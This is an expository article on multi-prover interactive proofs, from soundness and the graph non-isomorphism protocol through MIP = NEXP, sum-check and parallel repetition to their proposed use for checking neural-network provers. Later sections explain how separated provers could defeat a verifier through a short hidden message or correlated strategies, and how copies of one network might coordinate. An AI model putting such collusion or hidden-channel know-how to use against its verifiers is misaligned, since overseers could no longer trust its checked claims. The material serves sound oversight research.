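# Multi-prover interactive proofs and neural networks: what the theorems guarantee and where the guarantees stop

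## What an interactive proof guarantees

In an interactive proof, a party with little computing power, the verifier, checks a claim by questioning a party with a great deal of it, the prover. Everyone trusts the verifier, which follows a fixed program, but the prover may lie. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems need, have worked on such proofs since 1985 and have shown that a verifier can check claims it could never work out alone. In a multi-prover interactive proof, the verifier questions several provers who cannot talk to one another, which lets it check even more claims. AI researchers have since borrowed the design, using neural networks as the provers and sometimes as the verifier, in the hope that people can check the work of systems more capable than themselves.

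An ordinary written proof has a prover, who writes it, and a verifier, who reads it line by line. How long the prover took to find it doesn't matter. In 1985, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, also let the verifier toss coins and ask the prover questions. This verifier must tolerate a very small chance of accepting a false statement. László Babai independently proposed a similar scheme the same year.

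### Completeness and soundness

Let $L$ be the set of true claims of some kind, $x$ a particular claim, $V$ the verifier, and $P$ the honest prover, meaning the one that follows the prescribed strategy. The verifier must run in polynomial time, so its number of steps may grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of $x$. The pair $(P, V)$ is an interactive proof for $L$ if it has two properties.

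Completeness: if $x$ is in $L$, then

$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } x \text{ after questioning } P] \ge 1 - \varepsilon_c.$$

Soundness: if $x$ is not in $L$, then for every prover $P^*$,

$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } x \text{ after questioning } P^*] \le \varepsilon_s.$$

$\varepsilon_s$ is the soundness error, an upper limit on any cheater's chance of success. This version, with a separate error for each property, follows *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), which also requires the two errors to add up to less than 1. This excludes, for example, a verifier that ignores the conversation and accepts on a coin toss, because its errors are both 1/2 and add up to 1.

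Soundness requires a single verifier that, for every false claim and every prover that might defend it, accepts with probability at most $\varepsilon_s$. Because the verifier is fixed first, a cheating prover may study its program, choose the false claim that suits it best and prepare for that claim for as long as it likes, and the bound still holds. The verifier tosses its coins only after these preparations. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) remark in the journal version of their paper that the verifier need not trust the prover or know the prover's program, so long as it can trust the randomness of its own coins. The condition would be far weaker if it required only that for every cheating prover there is some verifier that catches it, because each verifier could then be designed to catch one particular cheater.

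Soundness is a worst-case condition that must hold for every false claim and every prover. Machine learning usually uses a weaker standard, the average error over a distribution of inputs. Hammond and Adam-Day give the example of a verifier that judges whether a piece of code meets its specification. Training for low average error aims to produce a verifier that is probably right about the next piece of code, though a prover may still be able to fool it with some incorrect program. To make the verifier unlikely to accept any incorrect program, training has to aim for low worst-case error.

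The soundness error limits the probability that the verifier accepts a given false claim, whatever the prover does. It is not the probability that an accepted claim is false. With an error of one in a million, a prover that submits ten million false claims may get about ten of them accepted. A rejection proves little about whether the claim is false, because a true claim also fails if the prover is incompetent.

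### Telling two graphs apart

Suppose a colour-blind man owns two socks, and a friend says they differ in colour. The man holds them behind his back, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. The friend is right every time if the colours differ, but can only guess if they match. The lecture notes *Computational Complexity* pair a puzzle about socks with the standard mathematical example, from *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991).

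A graph is a set of points with lines between some pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, it is enough to show the relabelling. Proving that no relabelling works is harder. Twenty points allow about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ relabellings, and when Goldreich and colleagues described their protocol, nobody knew of a short certificate that would rule them all out. The protocol doesn't need one. The prover and the verifier both hold the graphs $G_0$ and $G_1$, and the prover claims that they are not isomorphic.

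1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick $G_0$ or $G_1$.
2. It relabels the points of that graph at random and sends the result, $H$, to the prover.
3. The prover replies with the graph it thinks $H$ came from.
4. The verifier accepts if the reply matches the coin.

For example, let $G_0$ be a chain of four points joined by three lines in a row, and let $G_1$ be a star of four points with three lines meeting at one of them. The claim is true, and shuffling the labels doesn't change whether three lines meet at a point, so the honest prover looks for such a point and always answers correctly.

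Now suppose the claim is false because both graphs are chains, with $G_0$ running A–B–C–D and $G_1$ running B–D–A–C. Four labels allow twelve different chains, and the verifier's shuffle produces each of them with probability 1/12, whichever graph it started from. $H$ therefore gives the prover no information about the coin flip, and any answer the prover gives is right with probability 1/2. The protocol can hold against every prover, however powerful, because no amount of computing can supply that missing information.

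An error of 1/2 is too high to be useful, but repetition shrinks it quickly. If the verifier plays 20 rounds and accepts only when every answer is right, a cheater succeeds with probability $2^{-20}$, or one in 1,048,576. With 40 rounds, the probability is about one in a trillion. In the protocol of Goldreich and colleagues, the verifier sends as many shuffled graphs as the graph has lines, all at once.

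In other protocols even the honest prover sometimes fails, so the verifier decides by majority vote over many rounds. If each round gives the wrong result with probability at most 1/3, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the vote is wrong after $m$ rounds by $e^{-m/18}$, which is below one in a million at 250 rounds. These calculations assume that the verifier carries out each check exactly, because repetition does not help a verifier that misses the same kind of error in every round.

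### Secret coins and fresh coins

A prover that could see the verifier's coin would win every round of the graph game, whether the claim was true or false. Fresh tosses matter just as much as secret ones. If the verifier tosses once and uses the result for all 20 rounds, a cheater who answers "$G_0$" in every round succeeds with probability 1/2, so the other 19 rounds add no protection. A verifier that reuses yesterday's tosses is even less protected, because a prover that kept yesterday's winning answers can use them to defend a false claim today.

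Goldreich and colleagues note that a verifier that flips no coins can check only what written proofs could establish, because the prover can predict every question, write out the whole exchange beforehand and hand it over as a written proof. They report the same limit for protocols that never accept a false claim, so going beyond written proofs requires allowing a small chance of that error.

The verifier's coin tosses do not have to be secret. In Babai's version, the Arthur–Merlin game, the verifier Arthur may send only random strings, and the prover Merlin sees every toss. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that any interactive proof can take this form with two extra messages. For the graph problem, Katz's *Lecture 17* gives a public-coin proof that uses random hash functions to scatter graphs over a range of values. If the two graphs differ, the set of their relabelled copies is twice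 as large as it would otherwise be (after a correction for symmetrical graphs), so it is more likely to contain a graph that hashes to a randomly chosen value. Merlin may see the coins only after Arthur has tossed them, because if he knew them in advance, he could look for a false claim that happened to suit them.

### What one prover can prove

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them, and four of these classes matter here. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as finding the shortest route between two towns on a road map.

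NP contains the problems whose solutions are short and quick to check, even if they are hard to find. One example is fitting a school's exams into ten slots so that no pupil has two exams at once. The school can quickly check a finished timetable, but finding one may mean searching through an enormous number of candidates.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes. One example comes from a children's game in which players take turns naming towns. Each town must begin with the last letter of the one before, no town may be repeated, and a player who gets stuck loses. Deciding whether the first player can force a win, given a list of permitted towns, is a problem in PSPACE. A computer can try one line of play at a time and reuse the same memory for the next, so it needs little memory, though it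 may take exponential time. A short certificate is hard to imagine, because a winning strategy must include a reply to everything the opponent might do. *Lecture 14* (Barrington and Maciel, 2000) treats the whole class as games against a clever opponent.

Problems in NEXP can have solutions exponentially longer than the problem statement, and checking one may take exponential time. For example, one line is enough to describe the problem of tiling a square floor $10^{30}$ tiles on a side, using a handful of patterns whose edges must match. The finished layout would have $10^{60}$ tiles, too many for any verifier to read.

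Each class contains the one before it. Theorists have proved that NEXP is larger than NP, but several of the other gaps are only conjectures. P versus NP was still open when Aaronson (2026) wrote *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* on 24 November 2026, the day after Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of its algebraic analogue. Theorists also believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE is smaller than NEXP, as Fortnow (2026) noted in *Open No More* in October.

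IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with one prover. For some years it looked modest. According to the timeline in *Lecture Notes 22*, a handout on the subject, results from 1987 suggested that interactive proofs might be little stronger than written ones. Then, between 27 November and 26 December 1989, a run of results overturned that impression, and the last of them was Adi Shamir's theorem that

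$$\mathsf{IP} = \mathsf{PSPACE}.$$

*IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) proves that, with randomness and interaction, the proofs that can be verified in polynomial time are exactly those that can be generated in polynomial space. The proof relies on arithmetization, which turns logical formulas into polynomials. For the town game, the theorem means that a verifier can become convinced in polynomial time that the first player has a winning strategy, without seeing the strategy.

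No problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof with a single prover, because a machine with polynomial memory can go through every possible conversation, one branch at a time, and compute the best chance any prover has of convincing the verifier. Adding a second prover that cannot communicate with the first raises this limit to NEXP.

### Proofs and arguments

The soundness condition applies even to provers with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers often accept a weaker condition that covers only cheating provers that run in polynomial time, and they call the resulting system an argument. Fooling the verifier is then "infeasible (not impossible)", as Goldreich and colleagues put it.

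In a typical case, the prover sends a short fingerprint of a very long file and later reveals parts of the file on request. Many files share each fingerprint, so a prover with unlimited time could find two with the same fingerprint and switch between them depending on the verifier's questions. The verifier is safe only if nobody can find such a pair in practice.

Every real prover has limited computing power, but an argument system's guarantee also depends on a hardness assumption. That assumption is normally a conjecture, and even well-regarded conjectures are sometimes refuted. Theorists had long used the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem in NP, takes time exponential in the number of variables $n$. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted it with an algorithm discovered by an internal Claude model. The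 algorithm does not put 3-SAT in P, and it does not by itself break any particular argument system. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P differs from NP from 97% to 95% in response, then raised it to 96% after the November proofs. The graph game does not depend on a hardness assumption, because no algorithm could improve a cheater's odds in it.

A protocol is an argument rather than a proof if its soundness holds only against cheating provers with limited computing power. An efficient honest prover makes a protocol practical but does not affect its soundness, so a proof with an efficient honest prover is still a proof.

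### What the definition takes for granted

The formulas rest on three unstated assumptions. One is that the verifier runs exactly as written. It tosses fair coins, keeps them hidden where the protocol requires it, and makes each comparison correctly. This is a modest assumption for the graph game, because the verifier's program would fit on a page. When the verifier is a trained neural network, there is no such short program, and a theorem about the verifier as written does not automatically apply to the network.

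The definition also assumes that every claim is either in the set $L$ or outside it before the verifier asks any questions. The claim "These two graphs are not isomorphic" meets this condition. In Hammond and Adam-Day's code-checking example, the specification mixes ordinary language with unstated knowledge of the world, and they assume that translating it into a formal specification is impractical or impossible. People may therefore disagree about whether a given program belongs in $L$.

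Finally, completeness depends on the honest prover $P$ being able to do the required computation, and the definition puts no limit on its computing power. In the graph game, $P$ must be able to tell whether graphs are isomorphic. For IP as a whole, Goldwasser and colleagues cite a result by Paul Feldman that a prover needs only polynomial memory, but it may still need exponential time. If no real machine can do the prover's computation, soundness still holds, but the verifier may reject true claims as well as false ones.

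## How two separated provers check each other

A second prover helps the verifier because the verifier can compare the two provers' answers. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, but once the questioning starts they cannot communicate or see each other's questions. Much of the literature calls such separated provers "non-communicating".

### The clause-variable game

Two provers claim that a logical formula made of clauses is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes every clause true. Each clause joins three variables with "or" and may negate any of them, as in "x or not-y or z". The verifier tests the provers as follows.

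1. The verifier picks a clause at random, then picks one of its three variables at random.
2. It sends the clause to one prover, the clause prover, who replies with values for all three variables.
3. It sends only the chosen variable to the other prover, the variable prover, who replies with a value for it.
4. The verifier accepts if the three values make the clause true and the two provers gave the same value for the chosen variable.

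If the formula is satisfiable, the provers settle on a satisfying assignment beforehand and win every time.

Now suppose that every assignment makes at least a fraction $d$ of the clauses false. The variable prover sees one variable and nothing else, so its strategy amounts to a list with one value for each variable. That list is an assignment, so at least a fraction $d$ of the clauses are false under it. When the verifier picks one of these clauses, the clause prover can repeat the values on the list, but then the clause comes out false and the verifier rejects. Otherwise it must change at least one of the three values. It doesn't know which variable the other prover received, so the verifier catches the change with probability at least 1/3. The provers therefore lose with probability at least $d/3$, and

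$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts}] \le 1 - \frac{d}{3}.$$

Tossing coins doesn't help the provers, because a random strategy is a mixture of fixed ones and the bound holds for each of them.

The smallest interesting case has three variables and eight clauses, one for each choice of which variables to negate in "x or y or z". Every assignment makes exactly one clause false, so $d = 1/8$ and the bound is 23/24. Cheating provers can reach this bound if the variable prover always answers "false" and the clause prover does the same, except that it claims x is true when asked about the clause "x or y or z". They lose only if the verifier picks that clause and asks the variable prover about x, which happens with probability 1/24. If the verifier plays 163 rounds one after another, with fresh randomness each time, the probability that the provers pass every round falls below 0.001.

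A single prover who saw both questions would never lose. Any clause can be satisfied on its own, so the prover would choose three values that make it true and repeat one of them to answer the other question. The contradiction in the eight clauses appears only when answers about different clauses must be consistent, and the variable prover's list forces that consistency.

The eight clauses are also the best case for the verifier. As Johan Håstad notes in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* (2001), a random assignment satisfies a clause of three variables with probability 7/8. Some assignment must do at least as well as the average, so $d$ cannot exceed 1/8, but it can be far smaller. If a formula has a million clauses and some assignment satisfies all but one, cheating provers can lose as rarely as once in three million rounds on average. The verifier would have to play about 21 million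 rounds to bring the error below 0.001, and reading the whole formula would be quicker. A more useful protocol must let the verifier detect a single flaw almost anywhere it checks.

### Separated provers and written tables

*Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) introduced the model and compared the verifier to an interrogator checking the alibi of two suspects in separate rooms. The suspects may have rehearsed, but they cannot anticipate random questions. The model was originally meant for cryptography. For example, a bank customer might put two cards into a machine that keeps them from communicating, and the bank could then rely on that physical separation instead of a hardness assumption. Ben-Or and colleagues proved that two provers can do anything that more provers can, but left open whether two provers can prove more than one prover can.

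In *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser helped explain where the extra power of separated provers comes from. They proved that separated provers can establish exactly the claims that a written table with an answer for every possible question can establish. The table's answers are fixed before the verifier chooses which to look up, so they cannot depend on earlier questions, as a single prover's answers can. The table may be exponentially long, since the verifier looks up only a few entries.

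Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, give a short way to replace the table with two provers. To look up $q$ entries, the verifier asks Prover 1 all $q$ questions, then asks Prover 2 one of them, chosen at random. Prover 2 sees only that question, so its possible answers form a table. If Prover 1 departs from the table on any question, the verifier notices with probability at least $1/q$. The clause-variable game is the case $q = 3$. With $q = 100$, a Prover 1 that departs from the table in every round has at most about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 rounds.

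Babai and colleagues point out that the provers may talk between rounds, though not during one, without weakening this bound. Each round has fresh questions, and the chance of escaping detection in that round is limited whatever happened earlier.

The size of the table also limits what separated provers can prove. A polynomial-time verifier can ask only questions of polynomial length, so the table has at most exponentially many entries. Deciding whether a convincing table exists is then a problem in NEXP, because the table is an exponentially long solution that can be checked by going through every possible sequence of the verifier's coin tosses. So any number of separated provers can prove only answers to problems in NEXP, assuming they share only a plan and no entangled quantum particles.

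### How two provers reach NEXP

MIP is the class of problems that have a multi-prover interactive proof. In 1991 Babai and colleagues showed that the upper limit is also what two provers achieve:

$$\mathsf{MIP} = \mathsf{NEXP}.$$

To prove a claim in NEXP, such as that a floor $10^{30}$ tiles on a side can be tiled, the provers first turn it into a claim about a formula. The formula has exponentially many variables and clauses, but it is so regular that a short program can recognise its clauses, much as one rule about matching edges covers the whole floor. The provers claim to hold a table $A$ of values for all the variables that satisfy every clause.

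The clause-variable game does not work here because a false claim might violate only one of exponentially many clauses. The proof avoids this problem by using arithmetization, the technique used to prove IP = PSPACE.

The technique writes true as 1 and false as 0. "Not $u$" becomes $1-u$, "$u$ and $v$" becomes $uv$, and "$u$ or $v$" becomes $u + v - uv$. For zeros and ones, the polynomial gives the same result as the formula, but it can also be evaluated at other numbers. At $u = 5$ and $v = 7$, for example, the polynomial for "$u$ or $v$" equals $-23$. Such values have no logical meaning, but they are very useful to the verifier because two different polynomials of low degree disagree at almost every point, just as two different straight lines meet at most once. A cheater who changes a polynomial's value at one point must therefore change it at almost every other point too, or the result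 will no longer have low degree.

For the enormous formula, Babai and colleagues construct a polynomial $g$ that is zero wherever the table satisfies a clause and positive wherever it does not. The claim that the table satisfies every clause becomes

$$\sum_{w \in \{0,1\}^m} g\bigl(w, A(b_1), A(b_2), A(b_3)\bigr) = 0.$$

Here $w$ is a string of $m$ bits describing a clause, and $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ are the parts of $w$ that name its three variables. Every term is a sum of squares, so violations cannot cancel and the total is zero only if every term is zero. One of the squares forces the entries of $A$ to be 0 or 1.

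### Checking a sum without adding it up

The sum has $2^m$ terms, too many for the verifier to add. The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan had developed for a single prover, lets the verifier check the total in $m$ rounds. It works the same way on a sum small enough to work through by hand.

Let $h(u,v) = u + v - uv$, the polynomial for "$u$ or $v$". Its values over the four assignments of 0 and 1 to $u$ and $v$ add up to 3, because three assignments make the formula true. A cheating prover claims that the total is 4.

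1. The verifier asks for the polynomial in $u$ that results from adding up over $v$ alone. The true one is $h(u,0) + h(u,1) = u + 1$. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, and the verifier checks this total against the claim, so the cheater has to send something else. It sends $2u + 1$, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 3.
2. The verifier picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 5, and substitutes it for $u$. The cheater's polynomial gives 11, while the true one gives 6. The cheater must now defend the claim that $h(5,0) + h(5,1) = 11$.
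3. The verifier asks for $h(5,v)$ as a polynomial in $v$. The true one is $5 - 4v$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6. The cheater sends $v + 5$, whose values add up to 11.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 7. The cheater's polynomial gives 12. The verifier works out $h(5,7)$ for itself, gets $-23$, and rejects.

The cheater escapes only if a random number happens to fall where its false line crosses the true one. The lines $2u+1$ and $u+1$ cross only at $u = 0$, so the chance is 1 in 101 for that round and at most 2 in 101 overall. In general, with $m$ variables, degree at most $d$ in each variable (here $d$ is a degree, not a fraction of clauses) and random numbers from a set of size $N$, the soundness error is at most

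$$\frac{dm}{N}.$$

With 100 variables, degree 3 and a billion numbers to choose from, the chance that the verifier accepts a false sum is at most three in ten million. The verifier goes through 100 rounds, whereas computing the sum directly would mean adding about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ terms.

### Testing the table

In the small example, the verifier computed the last value itself. It can't do that for the enormous formula, because $g$ depends on the provers' table $A$. The verifier needs three values of $A$ at random points such as $(5, 7, \dots)$, but the table only has entries at points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1.

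The honest provers therefore extend the table beforehand. They fill in the new entries so that the whole function is multilinear, meaning that it follows a straight line whenever one variable changes and the others stay fixed. The original table determines these new entries uniquely. For example, a table with $A(0) = 1$ and $A(1) = 0$ extends to $1 - x$, so its entry at 5 is $-4$.

A cheater might fill in the extra entries with whatever values help it pass the sum-check. The verifier guards against this with a low-degree test. It picks random lines along which only one variable changes, looks up several random entries on each line, and rejects unless those entries fit a linear function of that variable. The hardest part of the proof shows that if nearly all such lines pass, some multilinear function agrees with the table nearly everywhere.

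The test cannot rule out a few bad entries, but they do little harm because the sum-check reads the table only at random points and is unlikely to read a bad one. If the provers have more than a small chance of passing both tests, the nearby multilinear function must satisfy every clause, so the original claim is true.

The last step replaces the table with two provers, using the consistency check already described. The verifier runs the sum-check and the low-degree test with Prover 1 and asks Prover 2 one randomly chosen table question. It rejects if the two provers' answers to that question differ. Repeating the procedure polynomially many times makes the soundness error exponentially small.

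The theorem does not depend on a conjecture about which problems are hard. NEXP is known to be larger than P, so some problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve still have proofs that a polynomial-time verifier can check. Proving the same for single-prover proofs would require showing that PSPACE is larger than P. The theorem does require the computation to be written out as a formula, and it can fail when the computation queries a black box (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*).

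Babai and colleagues show that exponential time is enough for the honest provers if a computer can solve the problem in exponential time. Other problems in NEXP may require more powerful provers, because a claim can have many valid solutions and both provers have to answer from the same one. They could both use the alphabetically first solution, for example, but finding it takes an exponential-time machine with access to a solver for NP problems. Babai and colleagues knew of no method that needed less computation. Nobody could build provers for the floor of $10^{60}$ tiles, even though the verifier's part would be feasible.

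### The PCP theorem

A table that a verifier can check by reading a few random entries is called a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP. For NEXP, these proofs are exponentially long. The PCP theorem states that every true claim in NP has a polynomial-length proof that a verifier can check by reading a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. To choose which bits to read, the verifier needs a number of coin tosses proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

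For the clause-variable game, the theorem supplies an efficient procedure that turns any formula into a new one. If the original formula is satisfiable, so is the new one. If it is not, every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction $d$ of the new clauses, and $d$ does not shrink as formulas grow. For example, an unsatisfiable formula with a million clauses may have an assignment that violates only one of them, but every assignment to the new formula violates at least a fraction $d$ of its clauses. The number of rounds the verifier needs then depends on $d$ and the desired error, and no longer on the size of the formula.

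The rewriting also implies that some quantities are hard even to approximate. Under the PCP theorem, as Raz states it in *Parallel Repetition of Two Prover Games*, it is NP-hard to tell a game like this one that the provers can always win from one that they can win at most 90% of the time. An efficient way to estimate their chances, even roughly, would therefore give an efficient way to solve every problem in NP. Feige, Goldwasser and colleagues, in *Interactive Proofs and the Hardness of Approximating Cliques*, had earlier used multi-prover proofs to show that even estimating the size of a graph's largest clique, a set of points that are all joined to one another, is hard. Håstad later showed that the 7/8 of clauses a random assignment satisfies is essentially the best that any efficient algorithm can guarantee, unless P equals NP.

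### Asking all the questions at once

Playing 163 rounds of the clause-variable game takes 163 exchanges of messages. It would be faster to play all the rounds in parallel, sending 163 clauses to one prover and 163 variables to the other in one message each. When a single-prover protocol is repeated in parallel, its error falls as if the copies were independent. Fortnow and colleagues assumed in 1988 that this was also true of separated provers, and they later withdrew two claims because the assumption was false.

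But each prover now sees all its questions before it answers any, so its answer in one copy can depend on its question in another. Fortnow and colleagues give an example in which the verifier sends a random bit $a$ to one prover and a random bit $b$ to the other. The provers reply with bits $c$ and $d$, and they win if exactly one of "$a$ or $c$" and "$b$ or $d$" is 1. Their best chance of winning is 1/2. If they played two copies independently, their best chance of winning both would be 1/4, but they can reach 3/8. Each prover replies with two zeros if both its bits are zero and with two ones otherwise. They then win both copies when exactly one prover received two zeros and lose both otherwise, so a win in one copy is never wasted by a loss in the other.

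In a game Uriel Feige devised, the second copy does not lower the provers' best chance of winning. The verifier tosses one coin for each prover and shows it only to that prover. Each prover must then name one of the two provers and state how that prover's coin fell. They win if they make the same statement and it is true. To make the same statement, one of them has to guess a coin it hasn't seen, so their best chance of winning a single copy is 1/2.

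With two copies, both provers agree to talk about the first prover's coin in copy one and the second prover's coin in copy two. Each prover knows one of these coins and assumes that the other coin matches it. The coins match with probability 1/2, and when they do, every statement is correct and the provers win both copies.

Raz proved that this kind of coordination cannot go on working forever. If the provers' best chance in one copy is at most $1 - \varepsilon$, their chance of winning $n$ copies at once is at most

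$$(1-\varepsilon^{c})^{\Omega(n/s)},$$

where $s$ grows with the length of the answers, $c$ is a universal constant and $\Omega$ hides another constant factor. The error therefore still falls exponentially, but perhaps much more slowly than it would in separate rounds. Raz's original proof gave $c = 32$, and Thomas Holenstein reduced this to 3. Anup Rao obtained the better bound $(1-\varepsilon^2)^{\Omega(n)}$ for projection games, in which one prover's answer determines the only acceptable answer from the other. The clause-variable game is one of these. With $\varepsilon = 1/24$ for the eight clauses, and the hidden constant set to 1 for illustration, the bound calls for about 4,000 simultaneous copies to do the work of 163 successive rounds.

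The square in Rao's bound cannot be removed in general. Raz's *A Counterexample to Strong Parallel Repetition* shows this with a game in which two provers claim to have coloured a ring of $m$ points with two colours so that neighbours always differ, which is impossible when $m$ is odd. The verifier asks both provers about the same point, where their answers must agree, or about two neighbours, where they must differ. With the best strategy, the provers lose with probability $1/(2m)$. If they play $n$ copies at once, their risk of losing at least one copy grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, whereas in separate rounds it would at first grow in proportion to $n$.

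### Checking the work of a SAT solver

The algebra behind MIP = NEXP was long of mainly theoretical interest. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, November 2026) applied it to SAT solvers, which search for an assignment that satisfies a formula. Anyone can check an assignment the solver finds, but if the solver reports that none exists, it needs to supply a proof, and one standard form is a resolution refutation.

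A resolution step combines two clauses, one containing a variable and the other its negation, into a clause without that variable. For example, "x or y or z" and "x or y or not-z" together imply "x or y". For the eight clauses over three variables, four such steps eliminate z, two more eliminate y, and a final step eliminates x, leaving an empty clause that no assignment can satisfy. This refutation takes only seven steps, but a refutation can be exponentially longer than its formula, and an ordinary checker has to read all of it.

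In principle one prover would be enough, because unsatisfiability is in PSPACE, but the honest prover would have too much work to do. The original single-prover protocol essentially requires it to evaluate the formula on every possible assignment. A more efficient single-prover protocol works only for refutations from the older Davis–Putnam procedure, which are much longer than modern ones. With a second prover, Czerner and colleagues' protocol handles any resolution refutation, and the provers' work grows only slightly faster than the refutation's length.

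The ResCertify protocol encodes the refutation as three multilinear polynomials. One lists the clauses, and the other two record which pair of clauses each derived clause came from. The verifier must check that the list starts with the formula's own clauses and reaches the empty clause, and that each derived clause follows from two earlier ones, so the reasoning cannot be circular. It combines these conditions into expressions that are zero everywhere only if all of them hold. It then runs a zero test, which is related to sum-check. It picks a random point and makes one prover justify the value zero there, step by step, until the claim depends only on the values of the three polynomials. It then asks the other prover for one value of each polynomial. A separate test checks that the polynomials are multilinear, as the low-degree test checks degree in the proof of MIP = NEXP.

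The verifier's running time is proportional to the size of the formula plus the logarithm of the refutation's length, so doubling that length adds almost nothing to the running time. Czerner and colleagues tried an implementation on 2,890 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 250 variables and 1,688 clauses, and all but 16 finished within an hour. On the larger formulas, the verifier was about 1,000 times faster than tracecheck, a conventional checker, and received about a thousandth of the data. The prover took about 150 times as long as the solver picosat had needed to find the refutation. The protocol therefore takes more total computation than an ordinary check, and it is worthwhile only where the trusted verifier's time is much scarcer than the provers'.

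The comparison also somewhat favors the protocol, because picosat and tracecheck are not state of the art. Modern solvers use more compact proof formats, and the protocol does not yet cover some of them, including the widely used DRAT.

The implementation omits the multilinearity test, so it assumes the solver produces an object of the right form and checks only whether that object is a correct refutation. Czerner and colleagues consider this reasonable when the solver's source code is public. They also stress that a verifier cannot confirm that two provers are independent, and conclude that multi-prover protocols can provide safety but not security. A buggy solver is unlikely to coordinate two sets of answers by accident, but an attacker who controls both provers could let them communicate.

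## What the provers are allowed to share

The provers may prepare together for as long as they like before they are separated, but the verifier's guarantee can fail if one learns the other's question. Intermediate kinds of sharing change which claims a verifier can check. Such sharing matters for neural networks because the easiest way to get two provers is to run the same network twice.

### A shared plan and shared random bits

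Suppose the provers agree on a strategy beforehand and each keep a copy of the same random string, $\lambda$. Prover 1's answer is then a function $A_\lambda$ of its own question, and Prover 2's answer is a function $B_\lambda$ of its own question. (Any coins that a prover means to toss alone can be part of $\lambda$ too.) The provers choose $\lambda$ without knowing the questions, so their chance of getting a false claim accepted is an average over $\lambda$:

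$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts}] = \sum_{\lambda} \Pr[\lambda]\,\Pr[V \text{ accepts } A_\lambda, B_\lambda] \le \max_{\lambda}\, \Pr[V \text{ accepts } A_\lambda, B_\lambda] \le \varepsilon_s.$$

Sharing random bits $\lambda$ does not let the provers exceed the soundness bound $\varepsilon_s$. Their success rate is an average over $\lambda$, and each value of $\lambda$ gives one fixed pair of strategies, whose success rate soundness already limits to $\varepsilon_s$. The provers would do at least as well by using the best $\lambda$ every time.

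Two copies of one neural network fit this description. Their plan consists of the weights they share and any instructions both receive before the questioning, and $\lambda$ is the random seed they use to generate text. Using the same model twice therefore does not weaken the soundness bound. It may help completeness, because honest provers have to answer from the same solution.

The argument requires $\lambda$ to be independent of the verifier's questions. If the verifier generated its questions from the same seed that the two copies use, each copy could compute the other's questions.

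### Free communication

Provers who can talk during the questioning can share every question, so a single prover could give both provers' answers. Any protocol that stays sound against them is in effect a single-prover proof and cannot prove anything outside PSPACE.

A short message between provers can do as much damage as unrestricted communication. In the clause-variable game, cheating provers win every round if the variable prover can tell the clause prover which variable it received, because the clause prover can then leave that variable's value alone and change another to satisfy the clause. For a formula with a million variables, that message takes 20 bits.

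### The CHSH game

Some correlations carry no message and still help provers coordinate. The standard example is the CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. The verifier sends a random bit $x$ to Prover 1 and a random bit $y$ to Prover 2, and they reply with bits $a$ and $b$. They win if

$$a \oplus b = x \wedge y,$$

which means that their answers must differ if both questions are 1 and must match otherwise.

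With only a shared plan, the provers can win at most 75% of the time. A fixed strategy consists of four bits: Prover 1's answers $a_0$ and $a_1$ to the questions 0 and 1, and Prover 2's answers $b_0$ and $b_1$. To win on every pair of questions, they would need $a_0 = b_0$, $a_0 = b_1$, $a_1 = b_0$ and $a_1 \ne b_1$. The three equalities make all four bits the same, which contradicts the last condition. The provers can satisfy three of the four conditions by always answering 0, and shared random bits cannot improve on this, by the averaging argument.

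Provers who each hold one of a pair of entangled particles can do better. In the strategy that Cleve, Høyer and colleagues (2010), in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*, describe, each prover measures its particle at an angle that depends on its question and replies with the result. Prover 1 uses 0° for question 0 and 45° for question 1, while Prover 2 uses 22.5° and −22.5°. If the two angles differ by $\theta$, the results match with probability $\cos^2\theta$. The angles differ by 22.5° whenever the answers should match and by 67.5° when they should differ, so on every pair of questions the provers win with probability

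$$\cos^2(22.5^\circ) = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2\sqrt2} \approx 0.854.$$

No quantum strategy does better. *Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) explains that an imaginary device called a PR box, after Popescu and Rohrlich, would win every time. It gives Prover 1 a random bit $a$ and Prover 2 the bit $a \oplus (x \wedge y)$. Each prover's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever question the other received, so neither can use the box to send a message.

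Copies of a network on ordinary computers share no entangled particles, so if they win clearly more than 75% of a long series of CHSH games, information about the questions must be passing between them. A result of 75% does not show that they are separated, because provers can have a hidden channel and not use it.

### No-signalling provers

Provers are called no-signalling if they can use any correlation that carries no message between them, such as the PR box. In *Polynomial-Space Approximation of No-Signaling Provers*, Ito (2009) lets the provers' answers depend jointly on both questions, as long as the probabilities of each prover's answers, taken alone, do not depend on the other prover's question.

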